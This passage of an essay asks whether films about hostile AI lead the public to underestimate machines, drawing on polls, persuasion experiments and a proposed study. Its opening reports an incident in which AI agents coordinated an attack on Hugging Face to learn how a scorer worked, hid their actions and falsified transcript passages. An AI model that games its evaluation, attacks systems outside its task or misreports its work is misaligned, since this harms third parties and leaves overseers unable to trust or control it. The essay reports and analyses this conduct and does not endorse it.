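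These agents outnumbered the machine characters in most films, but they were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched. Ultron controls many bodies with one mind, whereas these agents had to find one another and divide the work. One agent did much of the organising and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, in order to learn something useful for the others, as heroes usually do in films.

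The agents had a mundane motive. They were trying to get a passing score, and METR found no sign of a plan to harm people or take control of anything for its own sake. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check, so the agents' existing answers would have passed.

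The closest film villain is probably the computer in *WarGames*, which nearly starts a real war because it is trying to win a game. Unlike that computer, the agents could tell they were attacking something outside the exercise.

The agents tried to hide what they were doing, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. But they were hiding from the scorer, and they left an enormous record of messages that investigators could read afterwards. OpenAI didn't stop the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

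The incident supports one of Karnofsky's assumptions, that AI systems might coordinate with one another, since hundreds did so without any instruction from a person. It doesn't show that they would coordinate against humanity, because these agents cooperated to solve a narrow problem they shared. One agent on the board refused to join the attack and judged it malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the investigation posted on the forum LessWrong.

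The agents also acted right away instead of waiting for a better moment. In the earlier formula, d was close to 1 for them, because each run would end within days and they had nothing to gain by waiting. Agents that ran for months, or could pass their plans on to later versions, would face a different choice.

Noisy attacks are also the ones people find out about. If other systems had successfully hidden their aims, nobody would have reported them, so a record of failed attempts can't show that hostile machines usually fail or that hidden ones exist.

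METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. A reader on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US transport safety board has after a crash.

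Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used four years earlier, was one of the three. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the incident a major warning shot and wrote that it might be the last. The attack wound down without anyone defeating the agents, after many of their runs ended on 12 July. METR couldn't find out why so many had stopped at once.

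## Does watching machines lose lead people to underestimate them?

The complaint that films lead people to underestimate hostile machines is right only if people are overconfident about beating such a machine and films are part of the reason. Pollsters have come close to measuring how confident people are. It is harder to find out what makes them confident, and most of the useful experiments used stories about other subjects, such as reckless driving.

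### Polls about control

Americans don't sound complacent about AI. In a late October 2025 poll of 1,770 US adults (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025), 63% thought it likely that humans "won't be able to control" AI, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*.

In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey from about three weeks earlier, 66% of 2,000 US adults said that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. They had just read that superhuman AI's planning could "outmaneuver human organizations", so they had reason to think it formidable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, sponsored the survey.

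The table adds two weaker sources. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) describes a poll of Epoch Times readers, who do not represent the country. Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety* is useful mainly as a record of opinion in 2023.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Is it likely that humans "won't be able to control" AI? | 63% likely |
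| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Is AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI? | 66% good reason, 23% bad reason |
| Pointer, May 2026 | Epoch Times readers | Will humans keep control of advanced AI? | 69% disagree |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | US adults | Do you trust the creators of an AI to keep control of current and future versions? | 27% do |

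None of these polls asked whether humans could stop or defeat a hostile AI. Most of the films begin with humans losing control. In *The Terminator*, Skynet's makers lose control of it, but the resistance still wins the war. Someone whose whole idea of AI came from that film could tell YouGov that humans will probably lose control and still expect them to win in the end. So these answers mostly show how likely people think a conflict is, not whether they underestimate the chance of losing it, as the complaint claims.

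Another answer in the Yahoo/YouGov poll comes closer to the complaint. Android Central reported that 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since 63% and 61% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have given both answers, which means they think people will probably lose control of machines no smarter than themselves. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but Holden Karnofsky's argument from sheer numbers leads to a similar view.

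The 61% figure may be a sign of underestimation, since anyone who expects machines never to get ahead of people will probably expect a fairly even fight. But it doesn't show that films are the cause, because people could have formed the same opinion from seeing chatbots make silly mistakes.

### Worry and policy

Polls on fear are more common, but they don't measure whether people underestimate AI. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 41% of 1,509 US adults were very or extremely concerned about AI dominating humans, 28% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not concerned at all. Two weeks later, YouGov's August 2025 survey asked 1,128 US citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic.

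The two results are compatible, because people can fear domination without expecting extinction, and people who can choose only three dangers leave out others they consider real but less likely. Neither result shows what people think of their chances in a fight against machines.

Policy questions have the same gap. According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters of both parties say companies should build the most powerful AI systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. A voter might want that condition because she trusts an off switch to work, or because she thinks nothing else would protect her.

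These results count against the last step in the complaint, that people who have watched machines lose will prepare too little or support governments that prepare too little. After 40 years of *Terminator* films, nearly three-quarters of American adults in the Bryson Gillette survey supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until somebody had proved it safe. It is easy to agree with a pollster, though, and the survey had no question about what people would give up for a slower pace.

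### What people know about deception

The clearest sign that people underestimate AI concerns what it can already do. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a list of abilities and asked whether AI had each one now, would have it within some number of years or would never have it. Just under half answered correctly about AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer did about its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown.

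Wrong answers here could include "in two or three years" as well as "never", so some of these people may have been only slightly behind. But the ability to hide its aims is what makes an adversary capable. Chris Noessel had listed the idea that AI will not be able to fool people among the myths that screen stories spread.

Films are probably not the only reason people underestimate AI. HAL lies to the crew and fights disconnection, and Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. If people copied their beliefs from the screen, they would overestimate AI's ability to deceive and its will to survive. Perhaps they think of such behaviour as science fiction and so don't expect it from the program on their phone. Yudkowsky noticed something similar in his own conversations.

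People who scored well on this test were more worried. Among high scorers, 77% called the loss of control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 79% said the same of possible human extinction, compared with 52% and 48% of low scorers. People who merely described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more relaxed. In that group, 36% thought technical obstacles or the government would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 23% of all adults and 15% of high scorers.

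People may also be too confident that they would spot a trick. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 54% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether AI or a person had made something online. Only 21% had that much confidence in other people, and 56% said they had already mistaken something made by AI for the real thing. These questions were about pictures and text, not an opponent with a plan, but the answers suggest that many people would expect a deceptive machine to fool others before it fooled them.

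The complaint about films may involve a version of the same error. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, in which people think that the media influence others more than themselves. Critics who warn that *The Terminator* has misled the public rarely say that it misled them too. They could be right about the public, but their impression can't replace a measurement of the film's effect.

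### From beliefs to causes

The effect of films about dangerous machines is hard to isolate because most people have seen one. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, though that figure doesn't separate films from the other sources.

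A researcher could compare the 19% with everyone else, but the two groups probably differ in age, taste and interest in technology. Those differences could explain any gap in their beliefs. People who watch many films about robot wars may also have chosen them because they already found such wars plausible.

In a 2018 article, "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No", the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. That fits the idea that films warn people rather than falsely reassure them. But this is a correlation between viewing habits and opinions, and people can oppose a weapon without having any view about who would win if it turned on its owners.

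A 2008 study by the psychologist Markus Appel gives the complaint more support. He surveyed people in Austria and Germany about their television viewing and how strongly they believed in a just world, where people tend to get what they deserve. Those who watched more fiction believed in it more strongly. Total viewing time was instead associated with a belief that the world is mean and dangerous. Fiction seems a likely source of the belief in a just world, because its heroes usually get their reward.

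If stories teach people that the deserving side wins, viewers might expect the same in a war with machines. This is the most plausible way such stories could lead people to underestimate machines without anyone having to believe in Skynet. But the evidence for it is correlational, and people who already think the world is fair may prefer stories that reflect that belief. A general belief in justice also need not lead people to expect a human victory. A viewer who thinks it was reckless to build the machine might decide that humans deserve to lose.

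### Happy endings to warnings

Experiments can separate a story's effects from its audience's existing tastes, because the researcher decides who gets which story. The most relevant ones concern cautionary stories, in which what happens to a character serves as a warning.

Hamby and Brinberg (2016), in *Happily Ever After*, varied whether cautionary stories ended well or badly, which psychologists call ending valence. Across three studies, a happy ending made people reflect more on the story's message, and the extra reflection strengthened beliefs that matched the story. This suggests that a hero's victory doesn't cancel the warning. *Terminator 2*, for example, might be better at teaching people to keep computers away from nuclear weapons because its heroes survive.

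But a film about a hostile machine can suggest both that handing weapons to a computer is dangerous and that a few brave people can put things right afterwards. A happy ending might strengthen both messages. So Hamby and Brinberg's finding is good evidence against the claim that happy endings make people ignore a danger, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they make people overrate their chances once the danger arrives.

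Real warnings rarely have happy endings. In *The Effect of Ending Disclosure on the Persuasiveness of Narrative PSAs*, Orazi, Lei and Bove studied 137 narrative public-service announcements broadcast in 12 European countries in 2019. Of these, 74 were cautionary. About 60% showed a bad outcome, 38% stopped before the outcome, and 2% ended well. In a New Zealand announcement, time stops just before a crash. The two drivers get out and talk about their mistakes, then time resumes and both die. In a British one, a father speeds through a red light with two frightened girls in the back, and the screen goes black to the sound of brakes.

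Orazi and colleagues ran four experiments and found that showing the bad ending persuaded people more than leaving it out. Their explanation is that a definite bad outcome makes people think back over the events and imagine what the character could have done differently, which psychologists call counterfactual thinking. Without an ending, people try to guess what happened instead. The effect was larger among people who particularly dislike uncertainty.

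This gives some support to stories in which the machine wins. After *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a viewer has an obvious reason to ask what Forbin should have done differently. When the heroes win, nothing forces her to think again about the mistake that started the trouble. An unresolved ending, like the open road in *Terminator 2*, could be the weakest option. However, Orazi and colleagues compared a bad ending with a missing one, not a happy one, so their results can't be compared directly with Hamby and Brinberg's.

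In *Emotional shifts, event-congruent emotions, and transportation in narrative persuasion*, Schmidt, Winkler and colleagues (2023) varied the emotional course of a story. They had 100 adults, nearly all university students, listen to a nine-minute story about a student named Simon who gives up his degree to study something that suits him better. Midway through, his parents announce that they are emigrating. In one version this inspires him, and in the other he feels abandoned. Both versions have the same beginning and the same happy ending, set ten years later, when he has no regrets.

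Participants answered questions about leaving a degree two or three weeks before hearing the story, and answered them again afterwards. The version that stayed cheerful was more persuasive than the one with the unhappy middle. A second experiment, which changed a different part of the plot, gave the same result. Schmidt and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a change of mood would hold the listener's attention.

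Among the films Knight and colleagues studied, those with more reversals of fortune got better ratings. Schmidt and colleagues' result suggests that reversals might not also make a film more convincing. Their study used a story about changing courses, which is very different from a war with machines, and most listeners were women in their early twenties, so this is weak evidence at best.

Schmidt and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Alam and So, in which a bad ending drew people further into a story than a good one. This absorption, which researchers call transportation, predicted how far people's beliefs agreed with the story. The result seems to favour unhappy endings, but some of the differences could come from the stories' length and content. Stories with a change of mood were about twice as long as those without one, and the wholly positive story left out the information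 about risk that the others contained.

Taken together, these experiments don't establish whether a hero's victory makes a warning more or less effective. Most of them measured beliefs about everyday choices that people can make themselves, such as those in road-safety announcements, rather than beliefs about whether humanity would defeat machines.

### Fear that leads to action

Suzy Shepherd worries that stories about AI doom leave audiences demotivated, and research on fear appeals is a way to test that. A fear appeal presents a threat to persuade people to do something about it, as a photograph of a diseased lung does on a cigarette packet. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential theory that people who feel threatened also judge whether they can avert the threat. According to the theory, they act if they think they can, and otherwise they deal with their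 fear, for example by deciding that the threat is exaggerated.

That second judgement, about efficacy, has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that an action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can take it. A smoker may be sure that quitting would save her life and just as sure that she can't.

In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. An effect of that size would put the average person who received an appeal ahead of about 61% of those who didn't. Appeals that told people how to avert the threat had an effect of about 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for those that didn't.

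The result supports only part of Shepherd's worry. An efficacy message roughly doubled the effect, so a story that gives audiences nothing to do probably has much less effect than it could. But frightening people without such a message still moved them slightly in the intended direction, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. If the same holds for AI, a film in which the machine wins would be less effective, but it wouldn't make people give up.

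Most of the appeals concerned health and recommended things one person can do, such as using sunscreen or having a test. They also worked better for actions that people need to take only once. No comparable one-time action protects a person against a hostile AI. A worried citizen can vote, write to a politician or change jobs, but can't easily see whether any of it has helped.

A beatable villain gives audiences a sense that action works, but the action is usually fighting. Watching Sarah Connor crush a robot in a hydraulic press does little to help someone decide whether to support a law on testing AI models. Few viewers feel as able to act on what they see as President Reagan did when he saw *WarGames*.

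A small calculation helps to show which stories should encourage preparation. Let D₀ be the chance that humans lose a conflict if they haven't prepared, and D₁ the chance that they lose if they have. The reduction in the risk of a takeover that preparation buys is then

P(conflict) × (D₀ − D₁)

The invented figures below assume a 20% chance of conflict.

| What a viewer concludes | D₀ | D₁ | Benefit of preparing |
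|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can beat the machine | 95% | 93% | 0.4 points |
| Heroes will beat it anyway | 25% | 20% | 1 point |
| Preparation decides who wins | 80% | 40% | 8 points |

The first two viewers disagree about who would win, but neither has much reason to prepare, since either despair or confidence can keep people from acting. The third viewer would have to see a story in which what people did beforehand changed the result. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes close.

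A beatable villain could encourage preparation if the heroes won through a measure that audiences could support in advance, such as an off switch that someone had insisted on keeping. Most film victories instead come from improvisation, a lucky weakness or a last-minute sacrifice, so viewers see that the machine can lose but not that preparation matters.

### An hour with the warnings

Researchers have also measured how people respond to a direct warning about AI instead of a story. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) was designed to study the habit of describing AI in human terms, not the effect of warnings. The researchers recruited people in the United States through an online platform between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who had passed a reading test.

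Most participants read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of these articles used human language, such as references to how models "think", and the other half avoided it. Another 97 participants read three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's possible power with that of nuclear weapons. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions on topics such as who is to blame when AI does harm and whether testing can make it safe. They also rated how much they agreed that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems.

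Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's views. The warnings had a substantial effect, and people who read them went on to describe AI in more human terms. Hou and colleagues had included the warnings mainly to check that one session could change anyone's mind. Because it did, it is more believable that a two-hour film could too.

Hou and colleagues measured opinions straight after the reading, so the change might not last. Participants knew the study was about perceptions of AI, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also faced a test after each article, so they probably read more attentively than people read most warnings. The item about turning AI off concerns control, so someone could agree with it and still expect humans to win by other means.

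*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

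Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both times. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 didn't change them.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
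|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their answers the most, which matters for films because most people in a cinema audience are newcomers too. The result for experts is based on only two people. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if the talk tended to push answers up than if rises and falls were equally likely. This is good evidence that the answers moved, but it doesn't show why.

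The study of Soares's talk had no comparison group, and Soares helped write it. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book with a very bleak title, and they may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. They already rated the danger far higher than AI researchers did in a 2023 survey, whose median answer was 5%. The results show that an hour of argument can shift an interested audience by a few points, but they are weak evidence about other people.

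Like the polls, the survey question doesn't separate the chance of a conflict from the chance of losing it. Someone's estimate might have risen because Soares convinced her that AI is likely to turn against people, or that people couldn't stop it if it did. He argues for these claims separately in his book, and only the second corrects the mistake that films supposedly encourage.

### The *Terminator* films as warnings

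In September 2026, two journalists discussed killer AI in NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, in a week when warnings from people inside AI companies had been in the news. Scott Detrow, an NPR presenter, said he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for about two years. He took its lesson to be that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill you, and said the films now felt like "really important real-life warnings".

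The scene that frightened Detrow most was the one in *Terminator 2* in which a nuclear blast hits Los Angeles while Sarah Connor watches a playground. The scene is her nightmare about a war she later tries to prevent. He didn't mention how either film ends. If other viewers remember the films this way, the villain's defeat may matter less than its attack, and the series would mainly make a conflict seem more likely.

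Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent who has reported on both nuclear weapons and AI, preferred *Ex Machina*. He was struck by the end of the film, when viewers realise they never knew what the robot was thinking. It reminded him of the messages AI agents had exchanged during the Hugging Face attack. He said he didn't know what to make of the warnings, and doubted the world was heading for a *Terminator* scenario "just yet".

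Two journalists who cover the subject aren't a sample of the public. The programme had invited them to treat films as commentary on the news, and nobody asked either of them whether humans or machines would win. But Detrow is a counterexample to a simple version of the complaint. Since he was young he has loved two films in which humans win, and he came away worried, though he also said he didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos.

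### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have varied who wins a story about AI and then measured what people think of humanity's chances. That would be the most important test of the complaint, and it wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could write one story with two endings, one in which the machine wins and one in which the heroes destroy it. The two endings of *AI 2027* would almost work, although the humans in it win through caution rather than a fight.

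Researchers could randomly assign people to read a story in which the machines lose or a version in which they win, and give a third group an unrelated story. A fourth group could read a version in which humans win because they had prepared. Everyone would then estimate the chance that a powerful AI will turn against humanity and, separately, the chance that humans would lose if it did. They should answer again a few weeks later, because a brief change in opinion can't do much harm.

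The number of people needed depends on how large the effect is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. For an effect as large as the average fear appeal, 0.29, that comes to about 190 people in each group, or 760 in all. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task of similar length, so the payments would come to about $12,500. If a story moved people by only 0.1 standard deviations, the study would need about 1,570 in each group and would cost over $100,000 in payments.

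Even a careful study of this kind would measure the effect of one story, while the complaint is about decades of them. Nearly all participants would already have seen machines lose many times, so one more defeat might change their expectations very little. Finding no effect therefore wouldn't prove that the earlier defeats had none. An ending in which the machine wins would be more surprising, and researchers could probably detect a drop in people's confidence after it more easily than a rise after the familiar ending.
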